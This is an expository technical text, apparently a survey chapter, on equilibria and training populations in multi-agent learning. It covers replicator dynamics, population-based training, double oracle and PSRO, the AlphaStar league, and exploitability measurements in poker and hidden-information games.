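Part of the zero-sum guarantee extends to some games with more than two players. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game against each of several others, uses the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. If the total payoff to all players is constant, the average strategies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium.

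The proof extends the two-player argument. Suppose each of n players has an average regret of at most ε. Because the contests are separate, the payoff of a fixed strategy depends only on each opponent's average strategy, so no player could earn more than ε above their training payoff by playing a fixed strategy against the others' averages. The players' total payoff is the same whether they play as in training or draw independently from their averages. Their largest possible gains from leaving the averages therefore sum to at most nε. None of these gains is negative, so each is at most nε.

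*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) shows that an equilibrium may still offer a player little protection when several opponents change strategy. In its example, players 1 and 2 can attack each other or player 0, who can relax or defend. A successful attack wins 1 point from the victim. It is an equilibrium for player 0 to relax while the other two attack each other, each winning and losing a point. If only player 1 switched to attacking player 0, it would gain nothing, because it would win a point from player 0 and lose one to player 2. But if both attack player 0, player 0 loses 2 points.

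To fix this, they add a condition called subgame stability, which requires that at every equilibrium of the whole game, no player could gain more than γ in any single two-player contest by changing strategy. Each player's loss against new opponents is then at most γ times the number of contests that player is in. In the example, γ is 1 and player 0 is in two contests, so the bound is 2, which equals the loss described above.

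MacQueen and Wright extend the bound to games that are close to this class. In his thesis, MacQueen tested three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, a slightly larger game, with 30 runs each. Counterfactual regret minimisation found strategies in a region where each game was nearly in this class. The bound on a player's loss against opponents trained the same way averaged about 0.008 points a hand in Kuhn poker and 0.026 in Leduc poker. This may help explain the success of self-play in six-player poker, which a later section describes, but nobody has shown that the full game has the same structure. A toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which self-play agents do badly with new partners, was not close to this class.

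## The evolutionary folk theorem and what it says about training populations

An equilibrium mixture can describe the share of a population that plays each strategy, instead of one player's random choice. Nash sketched this "mass action" reading in an unpublished section of his thesis, and others rediscovered it many years later as evolutionary game theory, according to Hofbauer and Sigmund's *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003). Suppose a third of a large population always plays rock, a third always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. No member randomises, but a randomly chosen opponent is equally likely to play each move. The population is at equilibrium, even though every member has an exploitability of 1.

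The same interpretation applies to populations of trained agents, because some training methods copy the agents that do well and drop those that do badly. The evolutionary folk theorem describes where such copying can lead.

### The replicator equation

In a very large population, members meet at random to play a symmetric game. Let x_i be the share of members who play pure strategy i, f_i the average payoff of that strategy against a random member, and f̄ the average payoff across the population.

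Suppose pairs of members occasionally compare their latest results, and the one who did worse copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Players of i and j compare results at a rate proportional to x_i x_j. If the results are u and v, the expected movement from j to i, minus the movement the other way, is proportional to u − v. Averaged over many games, this is proportional to f_i − f_j. Adding up over all j gives the growth of i's share, in suitable units of time:

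dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j (f_i − f_j) = x_i (f_i − f̄)

The last step uses the fact that the shares sum to 1. The result is the replicator equation, in which each strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff advantage over the average. In a population that plays rock, paper and scissors in proportions 50/25/25, paper earns 0.25 and the average is 0, so paper's share grows at 25 percent per unit of time. Scissors' share shrinks at the same rate, and rock's is momentarily constant.

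Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, derives the same equation from a population whose members leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Multiplicative weights also follows this equation as the step size shrinks to zero.

### Four links between rest points and equilibria

A population is at equilibrium if the mixture given by its strategy shares is a best response to itself, and at a rest point if no share changes. Hofbauer and Sigmund list four links between equilibria and rest points, each with a short proof, which together make up the folk theorem.

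Every equilibrium is a rest point. At an equilibrium, all the strategies in use earn the same, because otherwise a player could gain by shifting weight to the better ones. Each therefore earns the average, so its share stays constant. Strategies that nobody uses stay at zero.

Every stable rest point is an equilibrium, where "stable" means that paths starting close enough to the point stay close to it. Bournez and Cohen (2018), in *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms*, prove this by showing that any rest point that isn't an equilibrium is unstable. At such a point, some strategy would earn more than the average, and nobody uses it, since the strategies in use all earn the average. Payoffs change continuously with the population shares, so this strategy beats the average by at least some ε > 0 throughout some region around the point. If even a tiny fraction of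 the population takes it up, its share grows at least as fast as e^(εt) until the population leaves the region.

If a path starts with every strategy present and converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. If the limit were not an equilibrium, some strategy would, from some moment on, earn more than the average payoff by at least a fixed ε > 0. Its share would then grow exponentially without limit, which is impossible because no share can exceed 1.

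Finally, every strict equilibrium attracts nearby paths. At a strict equilibrium everybody plays one strategy i, and any other strategy would earn less. Near the equilibrium, i still earns at least ε more than every alternative, so its share x_i grows at a rate of at least ε x_i (1 − x_i) and approaches 1.

### Where the converses fail

If everyone in a population plays rock and players change strategy only by copying one another, the population keeps playing rock, because nobody plays paper for the others to copy. So a population that has stopped changing may not be at a Nash equilibrium.

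An equilibrium can also be unstable. In Miękisz's version of the stag hunt, two hunters earn 5 each if both hunt the stag, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and a hare hunter always earns 3. One equilibrium has 60 percent of the population hunting the stag. If the share starts at 61 percent, stag hunters average 3.05, and their share rises until everyone hunts the stag and earns 5. If it starts at 59 percent, they average 2.95, and their share falls until everyone hunts hares and earns 3.

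Some mixed equilibria are attractors. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a game in which two hawks lose 1 each, a hawk takes 2 from a dove, who gets nothing, and two doves earn 1 each. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk earns 1 − 2p more than a dove, so p moves towards one half from either side. This requires a single population. If each player is drawn from a separate population, one population becomes all hawks and the other all doves. Similarly, two separate networks can take different roles, which a shared network cannot do.

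### Orbits in rock-paper-scissors

Call the shares of the three moves r, p and s. The logarithm of each share changes at a rate equal to that move's advantage over the average. Adding the three rates shows that the logarithm of the product r·p·s changes at the rate

f_rock + f_paper + f_scissors − 3f̄

The three payoffs are s − p, r − s and p − r, which sum to zero. The average payoff is also zero, because every win is another member's loss. The product of the shares therefore never changes. It is largest when each share is one third, and each smaller positive value corresponds to a closed loop around that point, so the population follows its loop forever. From a 50/25/25 start, each share keeps swinging between about 19 and 50 percent.

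Garrido-Merchán simulated the equation from a 40/35/25 start. After 50,000 small steps, the product of the three shares had drifted by about 0.015 percent. The average payoff is zero everywhere on the loop, so a plot of reward during training would be flat and look like convergence. Over a full loop, each move's average share is exactly one third, which matches the theorems about average play, but the population is never at equilibrium.

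Now let a win pay w, while a loss still costs 1. The logarithm of the product then changes at the rate

(w − 1)(1 − 3(rp + ps + sr))

The second bracket is zero at equal thirds and positive everywhere else. If w is above 1, the product rises until the population reaches equal thirds. With w = 2, each loop near the centre shrinks the population's distance from it to about 30 percent of its previous value. If w is below 1, the path spirals outwards. With w = 0.55, the value in Hofbauer and Sigmund's illustration, each loop near the centre nearly triples the distance. Eventually almost everybody plays rock, then paper, then scissors, in phases that keep getting longer, and even the time average need not settle.

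Hofbauer and Sigmund also cover versions with different payoffs for each pairing. The path spirals inwards exactly when the product of the three win payoffs exceeds the product of the three loss payoffs. Equal thirds remains the only equilibrium when w changes, so the equilibrium alone doesn't determine where the population goes.

### From populations to individual learners

The equation can also describe a single player who learns. In 1997 Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin studied a player who, after earning a payoff u between 0 and 1 from a move, takes a fraction αu of the probability of every other move and adds it to the move just played. The probability x_a of move a rises by αu_a(1 − x_a) when the player uses it, and falls by αu_b x_a when the player uses another move b. On average it changes by α x_a (f_a − f̄), which is the replicator equation again.

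Börgers and Sarin proved that, as α goes to zero, the learner's path approaches the solution of the equation. Garrido-Merchán points out that this holds only over a fixed, finite stretch of time, and rock-paper-scissors shows why that restriction matters. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the learner plays a copy of itself. Randomness in individual games then lowers the product of its probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors by an average of at least about 1.25α² of its value per round. With α = 0.01, the expected product falls by at least about 70 percent in 10,000 rounds, so the learner drifts outwards from the loop the equation predicts.

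Bournez and Cohen prove a similar limit for a family of rules in which one randomly chosen player adjusts at a time. They also note an error in an earlier published theorem, which overlooked that such learners can end up at rest points that aren't equilibria, because nothing changes once every player uses a pure strategy. They fix this by making players occasionally move a little towards a randomly chosen strategy.

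### Population-based training

Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced population-based training in 2017. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) describes it as a method in which the members of a group learn individually while an outer loop selects the fittest few and copies them. Truncation selection, a common selection rule, replaces the worst fifth of the group with copies of members from the best fifth and randomly changes the copies' training settings, such as the step size.

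Truncation selection differs from the replicator equation in ways that change the outcome. The equation assumes an enormous population and tiny changes, with strategies spreading in proportion to their payoff advantage. Truncation selection acts on a few dozen members and replaces many of them at once, based only on rank. The table shows a pool of ten pure players in rock-paper-scissors, where the two worst members become copies of the best one each round.

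| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under the replicator equation, a population with the same starting proportions would always keep every move above 17 percent. In this pool, scissors disappears in the first round, just before the spread of paper would have made it the best reply. The pool started with every strategy present and converged, but its limit is not an equilibrium. The third part of the folk theorem doesn't apply because its proof needs shares that change continuously and never reach zero.

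Real pools can recover lost strategies because their members are networks that keep learning between selection rounds. If a member of the all-paper pool tries scissors, it wins and learns to play scissors more often. Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm and on how much the members explore, neither of which the folk theorem covers. The third part of the theorem requires the pool to contain every strategy, which is never the case in a large game.

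A single network can also play a mixed strategy, in which case the equilibrium condition constrains only the pool's average strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool split equally among pure rock, paper and scissors players satisfies the condition, and so does a pool in which every member plays each move with equal probability. An opponent who knows the strategy of a player in the first pool can beat it every time, but no opponent can gain an edge over a player in the second.

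Garrido-Merchán proposes a stricter standard for such pools, evolutionary stability, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in biology. A strategy x is evolutionarily stable if every rare newcomer y either earns less against x than x does, or earns the same against x but less against y than x does. Garrido-Merchán describes this as exactly the property that developers maintain a league to achieve, since no single new agent could establish itself.

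In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, however, no mixed strategy can meet this standard. Suppose the population plays a mixed equilibrium strategy x, and the newcomers play y, one of the pure strategies in x. Then y scores 0 against x, so x scores 0 against y, and y also scores 0 against itself. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always-rock players who enter a population at equilibrium have no initial disadvantage. If a win instead scores 2 and a loss −1, so that the game is not zero-sum, the equal mixture scores 1/3 against rock while rock scores 0 against itself, and the newcomers die out.

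### Simulated populations of learners

Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 agents, each with its own three-score policy as described in the first section. In each round they paired the agents at random, and each agent took one policy-gradient step against its opponent, using exact expected payoffs. The agents started out playing each move about a third of the time. They ended up in three equal groups, one playing almost only rock, one almost only paper and one almost only scissors.

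Bouteiller and colleagues show that the policy gradient applies the replicator formula to the scores that determine an agent's move probabilities, rather than to the probabilities themselves, so a rarely used move barely recovers. If an agent plays rock 98 percent of the time and paper and scissors 1 percent each against an opponent who always plays rock, the probability of paper at first grows at 100 percent per unit of time under the replicator equation but at 1 percent under the policy gradient. Agents that come close to a pure strategy therefore get stuck there, except for a few that keep escaping towards the move that beats the largest group. These form a new largest group, and the cycle continues.

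The average over the whole population stayed near equal thirds. Bouteiller and colleagues attribute this to the random matching, which makes every agent learn, in effect, against the population average. In the hawk-dove game, the population also split into agents that nearly always played hawk or nearly always played dove, and the share of hawks matched the equilibrium. If the same two agents always met, each pair would settle on one hawk and one dove, so half of the population would be hawks whatever the cost of fighting, although the equilibrium share depends on that cost.

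A second population used learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in which each agent accounts for how its opponent is about to update. In rock-paper-scissors, all of these agents quickly converged to playing each move a third of the time. The two populations had almost the same average strategy, but any single agent from the first would lose nearly every game to an opponent who knew its favourite move. These results cover only single-round games with two or three actions, and the agents had no neural networks.

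### Ranking agents by long-run behaviour

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, propose giving up the Nash equilibrium as the standard for comparing trained agents. They argue that equilibria are hard to compute in general games, though they acknowledge that this doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games. They also argue that there is no settled way to choose among several equilibria, and that dynamics such as the replicator equation often don't reach any of them.

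Their model has a finite population for each seat, and all members of a population start with the same strategy. Very rarely, one member switches to a random strategy. Members then compare payoffs and copy one another until the new strategy takes over or dies out, and a parameter α sets how strongly copying favours the strategy with the higher payoff. The model therefore moves from one uniform state to another, and each strategy's score is the long-run share of time the population spends playing it.

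In rock-paper-scissors, with 50 members and α = 0.1, a single paper player takes over a population of rock players about 18 percent of the time. A newcomer with no advantage would take over 2 percent of the time, and a scissors player almost never does. The population spends a third of its time on each move. In a coordination game like the café and the park, it splits nearly all its time equally between the two outcomes in which both players choose the same place.

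Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that the scores are always unique and can be computed in time polynomial in the number of strategy combinations. That number grows exponentially with the number of seats. With ten agents to choose from for each of six seats, there are a million combinations.

Garrido-Merchán recommends α-Rank for checking whether the saved copies from a training run form a ladder or a cycle. In his example with three strategies that beat one another in a consistent order, α-Rank gave the best one more than 99.99 percent of the weight, while in rock-paper-scissors it split the weight evenly.

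The scores match the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors only because of its symmetry. If rock wins 2 points from scissors instead of 1, the equilibrium becomes 25 percent rock, 50 percent paper and 25 percent scissors. With 50 members and α = 0.1, α-Rank gives about 39, 39 and 22 percent, because rock players take over a scissors population especially quickly. With a very large α, every winning newcomer takes over almost surely, and the scores return to a third each. A player who used these scores as a mixed strategy would lose about 0.18 points a game to always-paper in the first case and 0.33 to always-rock in the second, while the equilibrium mixture would lose to neither on average.

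## Populations built from best responses

Double oracle adds a best response to the pool in every round, so it can bring in strategies that no member plays yet, whereas copying can only spread strategies already in the pool. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the method to plan a robot's route through a building in which an adversary has hidden sensors.

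### Double oracle step by step

Each player starts with a pool of at least one pure strategy. Every round has three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which each player may use only the strategies in their own pool.
2. For each player, search the whole game for a pure strategy that is a best response to the other player's equilibrium mixture.
3. Add these responses to the pools, or stop if the pools already contain both.

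The method needs an oracle for each player, which is a procedure that returns a best response. The table shows a run on rock-paper-scissors in which both pools start with only rock.

| Round | Both pools | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
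| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Equal thirds | Nothing earns more than 0 | 0 |

In round 2, both players always choose paper, because it beats rock and the pools contain nothing that beats paper. The run can't end until the pools contain all three moves, because the only equilibrium uses all three.

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the method always ends at an equilibrium. It must stop because there are finitely many pure strategies and every round except the last adds at least one. When it stops, let x and y be the equilibrium mixtures of players 1 and 2 in the restricted game, and let w be player 1's payoff. No strategy in player 1's pool earns more than w against y, and the pool contains a best response to y, so no strategy in the full game does either. By the same argument, no strategy of player 2 reduces the payoff of x below w. Neither player can gain by switching, so x and y form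 an equilibrium of the full game.

The best responses can also be used to measure how close a run is to equilibrium. Let b₁ be player 1's best response to y and b₂ player 2's best response to x. The value of the game lies between u(x, b₂) and u(b₁, y), whose difference is the duality gap. McMahan and colleagues stop the run once this gap is small enough.

In one test, the robot moved on a grid of 54 by 45 cells and the adversary had 328 possible sensor placements. Double oracle took 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while a standard linear programming solver took 104 seconds on the whole game. Double oracle was faster because some strategies, such as routes that go far out of the way, never enter the pools.

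### How long it can take

The proof does not rule out double oracle adding every pure strategy before it stops. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that it can add nearly every one, even when each player's equilibrium strategy is a single pure strategy.

In their game, two players each name a number from 0 to n − 1. The bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name n − 1. Suppose both pools start with 0. The best response is 1, because it wins 2 points and every larger number wins only 1. In the next round both players name 1, and the best response is 2. Each pool grows by one number per round. Until the last round, the current strategy loses 2 points to its best response, which is the most anyone can lose in this game.

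Players can name a number by choosing its binary digits one at a time, without seeing the opponent's digits. With k digits, the number of states grows only in proportion to k, but double oracle takes about 2^k rounds, which is more than a million for 20 digits. Starting from random numbers doesn't help much, since the expected number of rounds still grows in proportion to 2^k.

For zero-sum games in which players see everything that has happened, Zhang and Sandholm also assume the least helpful choice among tied best responses to prove their lower bounds. They note that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are often enough for strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate.

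### Policy-space response oracles

In a large game, nobody can compute exact best responses or list all the strategies. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the pure strategies with policies, usually neural networks, and the oracle with reinforcement learning. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts from a policy that acts at random. It simulates games between all the policies in the pools, records the average results in a payoff table, and uses the table to compute a meta-strategy for each player. It then trains a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy. Because those opponents stay fixed during training, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

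Several familiar methods differ only in the meta-strategy they use:

| Opponents of the new policy | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| The other player's policy as it learns | Independent learning, as in ordinary self-play |
| The newest finished policy only | Iterated best response, which cycles forever in rock-paper-scissors |
| All earlier policies equally often | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

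Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents learns nothing about situations that those opponents never reach. They therefore guarantee every policy in the pool a minimum probability of being chosen as an opponent. In Leduc poker, spreading 40 percent of the probability evenly over the pool brought play closest to equilibrium.

Filling in the table takes more computation as the pools grow. With 100 policies in each of two pools, there are 10,000 pairings, and each pairing needs many simulated games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) presents a method meant to remove these simulations, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) presents one meant to reduce the experience needed for training.

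Mixing over complete policies can also require a very large pool. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors four times in a row and see each result. In equilibrium, each player plays every move with probability one third in every round, whatever has happened before, so all 81 sequences of four moves are equally likely. A mixture of deterministic policies needs at least 81 of them to match this, while a single policy that randomises in each round is enough. Lanctot and colleagues suspect that this is why PSRO stopped improving in Leduc poker while a method with a trained average strategy went on to reach lower exploitability. Later versions of double oracle mix at each decision point instead, and Zhang and Sandholm report that the number of iterations they need grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

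### When the responses are imperfect

Suppose each trained response earns at most ε less than a true best response would. With b₁ and b₂ now standing for the trained responses,

max_x′ u(x′, y) ≤ u(b₁, y) + ε
min_y′ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, b₂) − ε

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

duality gap ≤ u(b₁, y) − u(x, b₂) + 2ε

So exploitability is at most ε plus half the measured difference, plus any error in estimating the two payoffs from simulated games. If the new policies no longer beat the mixtures, exploitability is at most ε, but we can't tell from the run how large ε is.

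In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the pools contain only rock and paper, and both meta-strategies always play paper. If the learner never discovers scissors, the best it can find is paper, which earns 0. The measured difference is then 0 and the run seems to have finished, but exploitability and ε are both 1.

This kind of failure is plausible in a game like StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds air units and uses them badly, its results get worse, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well.

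### Why exploitability can rise between rounds

Even with exact best responses, the mixture can get worse before the method finishes, because the restricted game tests it only against strategies already in the pool. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three strategies, A, B and C, where B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, and A ties with C.

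If both pools start with A, exploitability is 1. Both players then add B, which beats A, so the restricted equilibrium is to always play B. C beats B by 2 points, so exploitability rises to 2. McAleer and colleagues show that in games of this kind the increase can be arbitrarily large. This matters because in large games, developers usually stop PSRO long before it converges.

Their remedy, anytime double oracle, restricts only one player at a time. Each player uses the mixture over their own pool that has the smallest worst-case loss against any strategy in the whole game. With A and B in the pool, this mixture plays A two thirds of the time. B and C each win 2/3 of a point against it, so exploitability falls from 1 to 2/3 instead of rising to 2. In the rock-paper-scissors run, the second round would play rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, for an exploitability of 1/3 instead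 of 1. Exploitability never rises, because the pools only grow and the previous round's mixture remains available.

Finding the safest mixture against an unrestricted opponent takes too much computation in a large game, so anytime PSRO approximates it. A no-regret learner adjusts the weights on the pool's policies while one opponent network keeps training to beat the current mixture. With exact responses, exploitability can rise by only a small amount per round, and longer rounds make that amount smaller. With trained responses there is no such guarantee. In a tiny version of Battleship, exploitability varied more under anytime PSRO than under ordinary PSRO. McAleer and colleagues think this may be because the rounds were too short.

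These methods add only deterministic strategies, so in a 50-move version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium uses every move, they must add all 50. One well-chosen mixed strategy would be enough. Self-play PSRO therefore adds a second policy each round, the time average of a network that trains against the opponent's response network. In tests on small games, it had much lower exploitability than the other methods in the early rounds. But it tends to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO, and sometimes gets slightly worse, because the no-regret learner has to assign a weight to a policy that is still changing.

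### Cycles as a reason for a population

Ordinary self-play needs only one network, so a population must offer some advantage to justify the extra computation. It would offer none if each strategy had a fixed level of skill and the payoff were the difference in skill, because a copy that beat the latest copy would also beat all the earlier ones.

Rock-paper-scissors is the opposite case, because a player that beats the latest opponent may still lose to earlier ones. Many games probably combine this kind of cycle with differences in skill. Suppose each new copy plays the move that beats the previous copy's move and also gains 0.1 points of skill. A copy that plays rock then beats its predecessor, which played scissors, by 1.1 points, but loses by 0.8 to the copy before that, which played paper. It also loses to the copies five and eight generations back, and beats all the others. So the newest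 copy can lose to opponents that a recent ancestor could beat, even though training is making progress.

Vinyals and colleagues use this argument to justify training a population of agents for StarCraft II. Citing a 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues, they say that self-play may cycle through strategies indefinitely without making progress. A learner that also plays older copies of itself keeps losing to any of their strategies it has forgotten how to beat, so training pushes it to relearn how.

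### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind built its 2019 AlphaStar league on this reasoning. It trained 12 agents in parallel for 44 days and regularly saved frozen copies, called players, to a league that grew to almost 900 players. Every agent started from a network trained to imitate human games, and training penalised agents for moving too far from that network, partly to preserve strategies that exploration would not have found. The league had agents for each of StarCraft II's three races, which have different units.

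| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Purpose | Beat everyone | Find weaknesses in the main agents | Find weaknesses in the whole league |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, with earlier copies of them as practice when the exploiter wins less than 20% of games | All past players |
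| When a copy joins | At regular intervals | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after a time limit |
| Afterwards | Training continues | Return to the imitation network | Return to it with 25% probability |

The league matches a learner more often with past players it struggles to beat. If the learner beats player B with probability P, the league draws B in proportion to (1 − P)^p, where a larger p concentrates more on the hardest opponents. With p = 2 and three past players whom the learner beats in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the learner plays them about 1, 28 and 71 percent of the time. This weighting pushes the learner towards beating everyone, whereas uniform sampling rewards a high average win rate, which a policy can achieve while losing badly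 to one rare strategy. Exploiters that are losing heavily use weights of P(1 − P), which favour opponents near their own level.

Vinyals and colleagues compared opponent-sampling methods in a simplified setting with one map, one race and no exploiters. Plain self-play was rated 1519, nearly as high as the 1540 for an even mix of self-play and weighted sampling from past copies. But its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training, was 46 percent, compared with 69 to 71 percent for the methods that sampled past copies. Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it further, to 1824.

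About 3 million groups of three league players that included at least one exploiter formed a cycle, with each player beating the next at least 70 percent of the time. Only about 200 cycles involved main agents alone. Exploiters look for narrow counter-strategies and often restart, so much of the cycling is a product of the league's design. The main agents were close to a simple ranking in which newer ones beat older ones.

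To measure progress, DeepMind computed an equilibrium mixture over all the players in the league at each point in training. Most of the weight was on recent players, whereas old players would have kept returning to the mixture if training had been going in circles. One player entered the mixture when it joined on day 20 and had no weight left five days later, after newer agents dominated it. This is good evidence against cycling inside the league, but the measure can't detect a weakness that no league member exploits. DeepMind therefore also tested the main agents against 17 strategies trained outside the league, such as an early attack with cannons, and their results against these strategies improved during training.

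### What holds for the mixture and not for its members

An equilibrium over a pool is guaranteed to be safe only against the pool's members and mixtures of them. Extending that guarantee to strategies outside the pool requires good best responses, and even then it holds only up to the unknown ε. The double oracle proof doesn't apply to the league, because its main agents did not train against an equilibrium of the payoff table. Its exploiters searched seriously for better responses, but nobody knows how far they fell short of the best ones.

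The claim about the mixture does not apply to any single member, since each of the three members of the final rock-paper-scissors pool still has an exploitability of 1. A member's weight also does not measure its strength. In the previous section's variant, where rock wins 2 points from scissors, the equilibrium plays rock less often than in the ordinary game because the larger payoff for rock makes paper more useful.

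DeepMind drew agents from a league mixture for AlphaStar's first matches against professionals, but used a single main agent for each race in the later online games. Vinyals and colleagues note that these anonymous games do not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

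## Experiments in games where distance from equilibrium can be computed

Nobody knows how far AlphaStar was from equilibrium, because measuring this would require computing an exact best response in StarCraft II. In smaller games, computers can find the exact best response, so researchers can measure the exploitability of any strategy, including strategies trained by methods that no convergence theorem covers.

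### Heads-up limit hold'em

The best-known result of this kind concerns two-player limit hold'em, a poker game with fixed bet sizes. Zinkevich and colleagues had tested CFR on a reduced version of the game with grouped cards. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) worked on the full game, which has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. Their program, Cepheus, used CFR+, which resets negative accumulated regrets to zero after every iteration, so an option that did badly early on can be played again as soon as it starts to do well. The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores.

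A best response to the resulting strategy wins an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the strategy is reliable from the start of the game, though not necessarily in positions that arise only if its own player departs from it. "Essentially" means that a lifetime of play against the strategy would not show with 95 percent confidence that it has a weakness. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over all those hands has a standard deviation of about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. With an edge of 0.986 thousandths, this player would still have about a 6 percent chance of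 finishing behind.

The theorem for CFR applies to the time-average strategy, but Bowling and colleagues kept the last iterate. They did so because its exploitability had fallen towards zero during the run and storing the average would have taken more memory. They had not proved that the last iterate would be good, so the evidence for it is its measured exploitability.

### How a computer finds the best response

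To find a best response, the software fixes the opponent's strategy and works backwards from the player's last decisions. At each information set, it adds up each option's payoffs across the possible hidden situations, weighting each situation by how likely chance and the opponent are to produce it. It picks the option with the highest total and carries that value back to the previous decision. In the two-step version of rock-paper-scissors, against the 50/25/25 mixture, the software picks paper at the second decision. This makes "not rock" worth 0.25 at the first decision, compared with 0 for rock, so the best response is "not rock" and then paper.

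One backward pass through the game is enough to compute distance from equilibrium, but it has to cover every possible situation, which rules out games like Stratego. Even for medium-sized games, few researchers had software that could do it. Rudolph and colleagues tried OpenSpiel, the standard library of game code, on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory, and it ran out of memory on all five of their benchmark games.

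Their own software represents each player's strategy as a list of probabilities, one for each sequence of decisions that player could make. The average payoff is x·Ay, where x and y are the two players' lists and A is a table of payoffs. This form is roughly a thousand times more compact than the full game tree, and the software generates the entries of A as it needs them instead of storing them. Multiplying A by y gives the value of each of player 1's sequences against y, and a backward pass picks the best ones. One evaluation takes about 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine.

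### Five games and seven algorithms

Most earlier papers reported exact exploitability only for tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues argue that such games test the wrong skill, because a learner meets the same few situations repeatedly and can memorise precise probabilities for them. In a large game, it must play well in situations it has never met.

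| Game | Game states | Information sets | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 |

In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns bidding on how many of all four dice show a given face until one of them challenges the last bid. The other games use a three-by-three board on which neither player sees the other's pieces. In phantom tic-tac-toe the players try to make a line of three, and in Dark Hex each tries to connect two opposite edges. A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary version but loses the turn in the abrupt version.

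Three of the seven algorithms are generic policy-gradient methods in self-play: magnetic mirror descent, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, and a variant of PPO called PPG. R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash, also uses policy gradients but updates its reference policy in stages. The other three are neural-network versions of classical algorithms: NFSP of fictitious play, PSRO of double oracle, and ESCHER of CFR.

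For each of the 35 pairs of game and algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings with three runs each, or 5,250 runs in total. They then ran the five best settings for each pair ten more times with new random seeds, adding 1,750 runs. These reruns matter because the best result among many noisy runs is partly due to luck. Every run lasted 10 million steps, which is fewer than the number of information sets in three of the games, so the networks had to generalise in those games.

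### What the runs showed

No method based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR did better than the three generic policy-gradient methods, which performed about equally well. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO in most. NFSP and R-NaD matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking. The table shows Rudolph and colleagues' figures for PPO's average winnings per game, where a win is worth 1 and a loss -1.

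| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Dark Hex | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

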